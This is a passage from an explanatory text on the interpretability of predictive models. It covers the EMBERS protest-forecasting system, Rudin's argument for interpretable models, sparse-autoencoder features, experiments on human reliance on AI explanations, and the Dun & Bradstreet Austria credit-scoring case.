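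This trail records what the software did, unlike a SHAP value. It almost fully explains a planned-protest warning, because a single announcement can trigger the warning. When the warning comes from the volume-based model, the trail leads to a mass of tweets and other data, and the analyst also needs the model's weights to find out which inputs mattered.

EMBERS also generated summaries in English. Muthiah and colleagues reproduce one that forecast a violent protest by businesspeople in Caracas on 18 February 2014. It cited an article from the day before and five similar warnings from the previous two days. It also noted that this week of the year had been unusually busy in the past, with a p-value of 0.0046. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because if all 52 weeks were tested, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one looking this unusual by luck.

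The summary mistakenly dated an accusation by President Maduro to 16 December 2014, ten months after the forecast. It also listed students and politicians as the main participants, although the forecast was about people in business. The reasons it gave for the protest, such as inflation and crime, came from a separate inference step, so they could be right without explaining why the model had issued the warning. An analyst who opened the article could check the date and the participants, which is a good reason to deliver such summaries with their sources.

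The trail from a forecast to its sources could also endanger protesters, because it leads to the posts in which people call for a protest. Muthiah and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the forecasts, but argue that the remedy is accountable democratic government, not a ban on the research. They add that forecasts could help governments respond to grievances before a protest becomes necessary. But an authoritarian government could use the trail to find the organisers, so access to the trail needs stricter limits than access to the forecast.

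### What the scores measured

Analysts at the MITRE Corporation, not the developers, scored the forecasts. Every month, they compared the warnings with a list of actual protests they had compiled from newspapers. The table shows the results after 36 months.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 7 days | 9.76 days |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Quality, out of 4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
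| Probability score, out of 1 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Lead time is the number of days between the warning and the first newspaper report of the protest. The probability score is the average of 1 − (o − p)², where p is the warning's probability and o is 1 if a matching protest occurred and 0 if not.

Quality is the sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1, for the date, place, group and type of protest. In an example from Muthiah and colleagues, EMBERS forecast that people in education would protest peacefully about employment and wages in Curitiba on 10 March 2013. The actual protest was about housing and took place on 8 March in Matinhos, 84.5 kilometres away.

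| Part of the forecast | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Correct | 1.00 |
| Type of protest | Peaceful protest correct, reason wrong | 0.66 |
| Date | 1 − 2/7 | 0.71 |
| Place | 1 − 84.5/300 | 0.72 |
| Total | | 3.09 |

A warning with the wrong city, day and reason therefore scored above 3 out of 4. The average score of 3.4 was higher, but it does not mean that most warnings were right in every detail.

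The precision is also less impressive than it sounds, because the basic rules let the scorers pair a warning with any protest in the same country within seven days, and they chose the pairs that gave the highest total quality. In a country with many protests, even a poor warning had a good chance of being matched. A stricter version required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 kilometres of each other. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared EMBERS with a simple model that extrapolated from the previous three months. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher for quality under the basic rules and 1.0 higher under the strict ones, so it did add information about where protests would happen.

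### Forecasts without social media

Muthiah and colleagues also ran the system without some of its sources. The table shows how much each measure changed relative to the full system.

| Sources removed | Quality | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | +8.42% | +30% | +79% | −33% |
| News and blogs | −16.48% | −55% | +35% | −14% |

Without social media, the system missed many more protests, but its warnings came earlier and a much larger share of them were right. The paper does not give the values from before the removal. Since precision cannot exceed 1, an increase of 79 per cent means it was at most 0.56 with social media included. Precision was 0.87 in the month-36 evaluation, so this test must have used a different period or different settings.

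Tweets were sometimes reliable. In March 2014, planned-protest warnings from Twitter had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.15, while those from news and blogs had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.35. A tweet that announced a protest and had 20 retweets was evidently good evidence. The false alarms probably came mostly from models that used ordinary conversation, so an analyst should know both the model and the source behind a warning.

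### Fourteen days in Portuguese

In March 2015, around a million Brazilians protested to demand the removal of President Dilma Rousseff. EMBERS picked up the beginning of the protests but not their sudden growth. The developers traced the failure to the software that read dates. Early that year they had switched to HeidelTime, which had no rules for Portuguese, so they translated its Spanish rules.

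The translation was not good enough for the program to recognize some future dates. For example, it found no date in a 1 February announcement that protesters would return "em catorze dias" (in fourteen days). The planned-protest model ignored sentences without a future date, so it missed announcements like this one. The developers then corrected the rules with the help of language experts and tested them on older data. The corrected program converted the same phrase to 15 February.

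The system's separate steps were more useful for finding this fault than its audit trail. An audit trail starts with a warning, and the problem here was missing warnings. Muthiah and colleagues do not say that the trail revealed the fault. Engineers could, however, run an old article through each step and see that the date came back empty. A single network that turned articles directly into warnings would not have had a separate date field to inspect.

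In another failure, EMBERS forecast a nationwide protest in Mexico for 1 December 2014 but not the cities where people would gather, so it badly underestimated the number of protests. The developers had to examine the case by hand to discover that people had written the date as part of a hashtag, #1DMx, which the software could not read.

The onset of the Brazilian protests of June 2013 is harder to explain. They began after bus fares rose from 3 reais to 3.20 and grew into a movement of millions against corruption and police violence. Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote in 2014 that EMBERS had forecast the increase in protests, but according to the 2016 review, the system missed the start and forecast only the later growth.

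The trail could not show why there had been no warning. There may have been no announcements to find, the phrase list may have missed them, or the merging program may have suppressed a correct warning. Searching the archive could help distinguish these possibilities, but not establish whether anyone could have foreseen the protests. Muthiah and colleagues describe them as spontaneous, with a known cause but unpredictable timing. Many people were angry about corruption, but it was hard to predict that a small fare increase, unlike many other provocations, would lead them to protest.

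### The argument against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models to make decisions with serious consequences. She objects to post hoc explanations because they cannot match the original model everywhere. An explanation that did would itself be an interpretable model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the affected person does not know whether it is wrong in theirs.

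The case for interpretable models is strongest against explanations that try to imitate a whole model. A statement about a single forecast, such as that removing one message changes it, can be exactly right, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model again. But such a statement is still a very incomplete explanation, and experiments have shown that popular attribution methods can also mislead.

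Rudin also points out that an explanation can predict a model's output well but give the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to forecast whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS using race, among other things, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may have used only those.

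People can also combine interpretable models with other knowledge. COMPAS scores do not depend on how serious the current crime is, and judges who don't know this may fail to allow for it. An analyst who knows that organisers have cancelled a march can dismiss a warning based on the march's announcement, but would not know how far to lower an unexplained probability.

### Three rules for forecasting arrests

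Many people assume that interpretable models are less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or the number of previous offences. Her main example is a list of rules that a program called CORELS produced from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant

- is male and aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
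- has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is difficult because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for these data in under a minute.

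The three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false alarms, although COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. More inputs also make mistakes more likely. If one entry in a hundred contains a typing error, 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will have at least one, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

This comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it may seem. Experts designed COMPAS from questionnaires, and Rudin writes that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The rules therefore show that courts gain little from a secret and elaborate score, but not that simple models can match large networks. COMPAS also sets a low standard. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which 400 people recruited online each judged 50 short descriptions of defendants. These people were right 62 per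 cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

Rudin has better evidence from other fields. In a 2018 competition to forecast credit defaults, interpretable models did as well as black boxes with explanations. When she worked on forecasts of failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Understanding the models helped more, because it led the researchers to errors in the data.

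She also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Many models often come close to the best possible accuracy on a given dataset, and she calls this group the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model, so looking for one is worthwhile, though the search may fail. The set may also include two equally accurate interpretable models, and a defendant could get different reasons depending on which is used, so someone has to justify the choice.

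Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker alternative would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version of the ban, in which the user of a black box must prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Few could meet this standard, because failing to find such a model does not prove that none exists. The reporting requirement is easier to enforce and would at least show how much accuracy a company gains by using a black box.

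### When tested accuracy might be enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not require explanations from every model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Trials showing a treatment works justify its use. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls this a consistency argument because it holds models to the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions.

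Convincing explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because a theory implied that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because its staff can understand it, the hospital may miss diagnoses in some patients that a more accurate model would have detected.

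The two sides draw different lessons from a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed in 2015. A neural network had rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. This was true in the data, but only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Supporters of interpretable models point out that doctors can see such a pattern in a simple model and correct it. London replies that the forecast was right for patients receiving the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care, which nobody had tested it for. But a hospital has to notice that these are different tasks, which is much easier when it can see the pattern.

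*"Just" accuracy?* replies that fairness requires an explanation when a model helps distribute scarce medical resources. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who cannot explain their decisions treat patients with less respect, even if the decisions are right. He would allow black boxes when patients are in desperate situations or when doctors can confirm the result themselves. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds the case against black boxes convincing for systems that act autonomously, but not for all medical AI.

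The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. Developers can change a forecasting system at any time, as the Brazilian case shows, whereas lithium remains the same substance after a trial. And unlike a patient taking lithium, a babysitter who is given a rating may need to contest it.

London's concern about accuracy is stronger for text than for court records. A short list of rules cannot detect irony or take account of context as a large language model can, and in the 2026 challenge on suicide risk, large models clearly outperformed a smaller network. Rudin's claim that interpretable models differ little in accuracy from black-box models is about structured data. For images, she describes networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular bird, and calculate the result from the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones researchers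 had derived them from, but this does not show that interpretable models can be as accurate for social-media posts.

### Which view EMBERS supports

The EMBERS results support Rudin's view that interpretable models deserve a serious attempt. Its phrase list and regressions produced useful forecasts, and analysts could check many of them by reading one article. But the developers did not report a comparison with a large neural network, so the results cannot show that the simpler methods were as accurate. The failures in Brazil and Mexico suggest that they were not. The simple rules caused these failures, although they also made the fault easier to find. A modern language model would probably have interpreted both "em catorze dias" and #1DMx correctly.

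London's approach fits EMBERS better than most systems that forecast from posts, because an outside organisation checked its forecasts against real events every month. Facebook has published no comparable results for its suicide alerts, and Predictim published none for its ratings, so neither company could rely on tested accuracy. Even EMBERS's monthly scores could show that forecasts for Brazil had become worse, but only after the protests had happened, and they could not identify the cause.

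Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a system forecasts rare events. Muthiah and colleagues identified 13 cases in which a country had far more protests in a month than expected from the previous three months. EMBERS forecast a larger share of these protests than the simple comparison model did. But 13 cases, several of them consecutive months of the same unrest, are too few to establish how reliable EMBERS would be in the next crisis.

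Analysts' need for explanation depended on their work. Some asked for as many warnings as possible and checked them with their own methods, so they could accept an unexplained score if they had the sources. Others wanted to study questions such as whether disruptions in oil markets lead to unrest, and a probability without reasons was nearly useless to them, however accurate.

Later researchers have used neural networks for similar forecasts. *Identifying geopolitical event precursors using attention-based LSTMs*, for example, uses attention to pick out earlier events that may lead to unrest. But attention weights may not show what influenced a forecast.

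### Readable features from a network

A newer approach tries to combine a neural network's ability to analyse text with a simple model's transparency. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) summarises a method that Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025. A language model first turns each text into a vector, and a sparse autoencoder converts the vector into a list of features, only a few of which are active for any text. LASSO or another simple model then selects the features that best predict the outcome. Finally, a language model names a feature by comparing texts that strongly activate it with texts that do not activate it.

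As an invented example, suppose a model of this kind forecasts protests from two features of a day's posts, A and B:

z = −2 + 1.5A + 0.8B

Feature A is named "calls for people to gather" and feature B "anger about prices". On a day when A is 2 and B is 0.5, z is 1.4, which the logistic formula converts to a probability of 80 per cent. Without A, the probability would be 17 per cent. Anyone can follow this calculation without a separate method to approximate it. But the explanation is wrong if feature A also responds to concert announcements.

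*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a 2025 paper, argues that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts that researchers did not think of in advance. For known concepts, other methods often work as well. A phrase list might therefore still be enough for EMBERS to detect announcements, while sparse autoencoders could look for unexpected grievances such as the toilet-paper shortage. A search through many features will turn up some coincidences, so the features it finds need a separate test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) likewise recommends both searching for hypotheses and testing them.

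Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, used a similar approach to follow trends in 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 128 features, allowing up to four per post, and kept 86 of them after removing those that were too general, too rare or off the subject. They then described how often each feature appeared over time with a line that could bend only when OpenAI released a major model or function:

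frequency at time t = β₀ + Σ_j γ_j max(0, t − τ_j)

Here τ_j is the date of release j, and γ_j is the change in slope from that date. The researchers repeated the calculation on 100 random resamples of the posts and reported a change in slope only if it appeared in at least 50. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about emotional attachment to it began to rise more steeply when GPT-4o was released in May 2024. A version of the method for live monitoring could have detected the growth in emotional use by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it.

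The formula's simplicity makes one of its limitations easy to see. The line can bend only on a release date, so a rise that began a few weeks later for another reason might appear to start with the release. Dai and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the change.

### Whether the feature names can be trusted

Dai and colleagues had a language model, gpt-4.1-mini, generate three names for each feature and chose the one that best distinguished posts with the feature from posts without it. The same model then labelled every post according to these names, and the trends are based on the labels. The advantage is that the researchers counted what the name describes, even if the original feature was slightly different. But gpt-4.1-mini is also a black box, and if it misinterprets sarcastic praise, for example, the same error could affect both the feature's name and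 the posts' labels.

The posts behind a feature can also change while its name stays the same. One feature covers personal stories about ChatGPT's positive impact. The share of these posts about mental health rose from 14 per cent before GPT-4o to 41 per cent afterwards. Another feature covers posts that mention a "bot" or "chatbot". The share of these discussing the psychological effects of chatbots rose from 1 per cent in January 2023 to 24 per cent in November 2025. A forecasting model that learned a weight for either feature in 2023 would later apply it to quite different posts, and its explanation would look the same.

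Dai and colleagues found these changes by dividing the features into narrower ones. Even then, 48 per cent of the chatbot feature's posts did not fit its four new names well. For a feature about requests for help, the figure was 26 per cent. Short names evidently leave out much of what a feature contains.

The features that a sparse autoencoder learns may depend on chance. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". An analyst who retrained the autoencoder could therefore get a different list of reasons, even if the forecasts were equally accurate. Training several autoencoders and keeping only the features that recur would reduce this risk, but a recurring feature can still have a misleading name.

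People can test a feature's name by reading posts that activate the feature strongly, posts that activate it weakly, and posts that fit the name but do not activate it. They should repeat this with recent posts, since the content of posts can change. For a single forecast, an audit trail like that of EMBERS could link each feature to the posts that activated it that day. An analyst who opened the posts linked to "calls for people to gather" would quickly notice if most were advertising a concert.

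## Experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions

An analyst who finds a feature's name convincing may never open the posts behind it. To test how people respond to explanations, researchers show all participants the same forecasts from a model but give explanations to only some of them.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

An explanation can make people trust a forecast more, but this helps them only if the forecast is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right forecasts and rejecting wrong ones, while over-reliance means accepting wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no forecasts and 80 are right. A person decides correctly when they accept one of those 80 or reject one of the other 20.

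| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 66 |
| Persuasive explanation | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| Informative explanation | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 80 |

People accept 66 forecasts without an explanation and 90 with the persuasive one. With the persuasive explanation, they catch only 2 of the 20 errors instead of 10, but still make more correct decisions overall, only because most of the forecasts are right. With the informative explanation, they accept only two more forecasts than without an explanation, but make 14 more correct decisions.

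If only 40 of the 100 forecasts were right and people accepted the same shares of right and wrong ones, the persuasive explanation would reduce correct decisions from 58 to 42. Forecasts of suicide risk are more like this case, because about nine in ten warnings on the Dutch youth forum were false. An explanation that merely persuaded moderators to accept more warnings would mostly add false alarms.

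Asking people how much they trust a model is a poor substitute for recording whether they follow its recommendations. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### The flat with three bathrooms

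*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, on whether seeing how a simple model works helps people use it. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight features. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same for everyone.

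In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who had the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary flats, people would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, which the model priced too high. Participants who saw the weights corrected this price less than those who did not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to American averages, had the same result. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat's odd layout.

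This weakens Rudin's argument that people can combine an interpretable model with their own knowledge. The participants had all the information they needed to spot the error, but many did not use it. The weights were still useful to the researchers, who saw that the model overvalued extra bathrooms and used this to choose the unusual flats. An auditor has time for this kind of analysis, but someone pricing one flat after another may not.

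### Highlighted words in reviews and tweets

In many earlier experiments, the model was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it improved their results. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Participants with AI help saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of words highlighted by LIME, and for the test questions it was a short written argument.

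People judging beer reviews without help were right 82 per cent of the time, and the model was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88 per cent. In all three tasks, people who saw explanations were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the model's answer and confidence. For beer reviews and test questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

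For book reviews, the explanations helped even when the model was wrong. Without help, most people could correctly judge the reviews the model got wrong, so they may have noticed its mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

A study of tweets comes closer to the forecasts that companies make from social media, but it had no human participants. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis Application for Social Media Crisis Management in Retail*, Cirqueira, Almeida and colleagues imagined marketing analysts handling complaints about new electronic products. They trained a small neural network on 1,467 tweets and explained its labels with LIME and SHAP. To estimate how confident an analyst would be, they deleted words in each method's order of importance until the label changed. For the network's most confident predictions, the label changed after they deleted about two words with LIME and one with SHAP,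 compared with three and four when they deleted words at random.

This supports the claim that the listed words influenced the network, but it cannot show whether an analyst would trust the label, notice if it was wrong, or answer a customer better. Cirqueira and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with people are still needed.

### Explanations written by language models

Fluent written reasons might persuade people more than highlighted words. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and asked them to judge whether a model's answers were right. Half of the answers were right. The participants had finished high school but could rarely solve the questions themselves.

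| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's abstract states that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The table supports this only for one-sided arguments, and even those raised the share of wrong answers accepted by less than four percentage points. Each group had 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

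Participants also rated whether the explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5 per cent of the reasoning texts. However, the arguments could not have recorded how the AI reached its answer, because a different model wrote them afterwards.

A larger experiment found a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but had no statistically significant effect on how often people rejected wrong advice (40.0 per cent without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them). Overall, participants made about 62 per cent of their decisions correctly without explanations and 65 per cent with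 them, but would have got 75 per cent right by accepting all the advice.

Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. When the two agreed, these participants rejected 25 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who did not see the assessments. Agreement was not evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could share its mistakes.

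In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), neutral and mildly persuasive explanations made people follow predictions more often, while extremely persuasive ones had less effect. None changed accuracy significantly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that in a visual reasoning task, most of the gain came from the prediction itself, and the type of additional support made no significant difference. This agrees with an earlier meta-analysis cited by Mishra and colleagues, in which AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further.

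### Factory workers, doctors and moderators

Explanations can help people catch errors if people can check the explanations against something they can see. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* with Siemens factory workers, who looked for defects in pictures of electronic products, and with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Everyone saw the model's score, and half the groups also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without a defect or lesion.

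| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Only the factory workers became better at rejecting wrong predictions. They had a picture of a faultless product for comparison, so they could check the marked area for a missing part. The radiologists had no such reference for each patient. They became more accurate because they accepted more right predictions, even though they rejected fewer wrong ones.

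When a highlighted phrase might be a song lyric, a moderator can look it up, and so is in a similar position to the factory worker. But nothing in a teenager's posts can confirm a forecast that the teenager will report suicidal thoughts next month.

Many medical studies do not separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction. In the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of 34 studies found better diagnostic performance with explained AI, and four found no significant change. But the studies mostly compared performance before and after doctors received the AI's help, so the prediction alone might have produced much of the improvement.

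Experience does not fully protect doctors from over-reliance on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

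Seeing what happens to patients may not correct the problem either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians kept following an AI's wrong classification of patients even though the recoveries they observed contradicted it.

The best evidence on moderators concerns their speed. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, asked 25 professional Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts as text alone, a third with the rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with highlighted passages and labels such as the target of an insult. The labelled passages reduced the average time per post by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 per cent, which saves about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Showing the rule saved no time, and most moderators looked at it only when in doubt.

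Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even when the researchers deliberately supplied wrong ones. Calabrese and colleagues cite another study in which wrong explanations did change the judgements of less experienced annotators. Professional moderators may be harder to mislead because they know the rules well. The explanations in the Snapchat study came mainly from human annotations and were right far more often than those of existing models, so moderators might save less time in practice.

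It is harder to tell from this evidence whether explanations improve intelligence analysts' decisions. Requests from analysts who used EMBERS show what they wanted from the system, but not whether its audit trail improved their decisions.

### Judging first, and warnings about unusual cases

People may notice more of a model's errors if they form their own opinion before seeing its forecast. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants price all the flats before telling them about the model. Participants who then saw the model's weights corrected its errors as well as those who did not. This suggests that judging first helped, but the evidence comes from comparing separate experiments, which also differed in other ways.

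The drawback is that people have to do the whole task themselves before they get any help. Hiding the score would also only partly solve the problem for Facebook's reviewers, because they would still know that software or a user had flagged the post. The company could mix in unflagged posts, but this would give reviewers more work and put more people's posts under review.

In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model's price more than participants who didn't see the message, and seeing the model's weights no longer made a significant difference. The researchers knew which flats were unusual because they had chosen them. A company would need another way to identify such cases, perhaps a second model, which could miss some.

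### Evidence for and against

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports, from an exploratory analysis, that arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when a language model's guess was wrong. It found no evidence that people with the model's help were more accurate than the model alone.

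Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from explaining the two most likely answers instead of one. They also tried explaining both answers only when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often on those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they could not work out the right answer even when they doubted the model's.

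Arguments on both sides take longer to read and can lead people to abandon a right answer. They may also change how much evidence people demand before making an accusation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy can hide such a shift. For example, one group of analysts might miss 10 guilty suspects and accuse 10 innocent people, while another misses 2 guilty suspects and accuses 18 innocent people. Both groups make 20 mistakes, but the second harms eight more innocent people.

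Another option is to give people the source documents. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), all participants could open the evidence the AI had used. Those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less were more likely to use the evidence. The people most at risk of relying too much on the AI may therefore be the least likely to check its sources.

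### A second person for disagreements

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) considers a procedure in which the person never sees the model's forecast. The person and the model judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. If both people have accuracy H, the model has accuracy A, and their errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

HA + H × [H(1 − A) + A(1 − H)]

The first term is the chance that the first person and the model are both right. The part in square brackets is the chance that they disagree, and H is the chance that the second person then decides correctly. If H is 0.7 and A is 0.8, the first person and the model disagree in 38 per cent of cases, and the procedure is right in 82.6 per cent.

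If the person receives the forecast as advice instead, accuracy is

HA + H(1 − A)(1 − f) + (1 − H)Ar

Here f is the share of wrong advice that people accept when their own judgement was right, and r is the share of right advice they accept when their own judgement was wrong. If f is 0.5 and r is 0.6, accuracy is 77.4 per cent, below the model's own 80 per cent. Advice would do as well as the procedure with a second person if f fell to 0.3 and r rose to 0.7. If people and the model are only moderately accurate, advice can work better than that procedure even when people have only a modest ability to tell good advice from bad, because the second person is often wrong too.

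The procedure avoids over-reliance, but it requires a second person to review more than a third of cases in this example. It also catches errors only if the first person and the model disagree. If both misclassify a song lyric as a threat, nobody else reviews the post.

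## What a company must explain: the Dun and Bradstreet Austria judgment

The participants in these experiments could reject a forecast they disagreed with, but a person affected by a forecast usually can't, and may never learn the reason for it. In 2016 the British insurer Admiral tried to price car insurance using a score computed from Facebook posts. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about a phone contract, on what a company must explain about an automated score.

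### Car insurance from Facebook posts

Admiral planned to launch an app called firstcarquote on 2 November 2016. With their permission, it would analyse first-time drivers' posts and likes to estimate how safely they were likely to drive. Glenday (2016) reported in *Facebook stamps out Admiral's plan to analyse user data* that writing lists and arranging to meet friends at a definite time would count in a driver's favour. Frequent exclamation marks would count against the driver, as would writing "always" or "never" instead of "maybe".

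According to DataIQ, Admiral offered discounts of 5 to 15 per cent, up to £350, and promised never to raise a price because of someone's posts. But if two drivers both start with a quote of £2,000, one who writes lists might pay £1,700 and one who likes exclamation marks the full £2,000. Without an explanation, the second driver could not find out that their punctuation had cost them £300.

Facebook blocked Admiral's plan on launch day (Borrell, 2016, *Facebook blocks plan to discount car insurance based on social media posts*). The app breached a section of Facebook's platform policy that limits how developers may use its data (IBTimes UK, *Facebook blocks 'shambolic and intrusive' Admiral insurance discount tool*). Admiral launched a reduced version that let drivers log in with Facebook and share some information for a faster, discounted quote (Autocar, 2016, *Admiral shelves Facebook-snooping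 insurance product*). As with Predictim two years later, a platform stopped the scoring by enforcing its own rules, so nobody had to decide what explanation the company owed the people it scored.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court documents call CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy. The case concerned socio-demographic data, such as date of birth, address and sex, not social-media posts.

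The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had forecast her behaviour.

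That decision became final, but the company disclosed nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, concluded that the company had done enough. CK sued again. Vienna's Administrative Court then noticed that the information she had received contradicted the refusal. The score disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, but the company had actually profiled her as unable to afford €10 a month. Equal weighting therefore probably did not describe how the company had reached the result it gave the operator. The contradiction was obvious only because the disclosed score was so good, and the same explanation would have seemed plausible if the score had been mediocre.

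An expert appointed by the court listed what CK would need:

- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. Such a list could contain other people's data. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the EU, which interprets EU law for national courts, how much information CK could demand.

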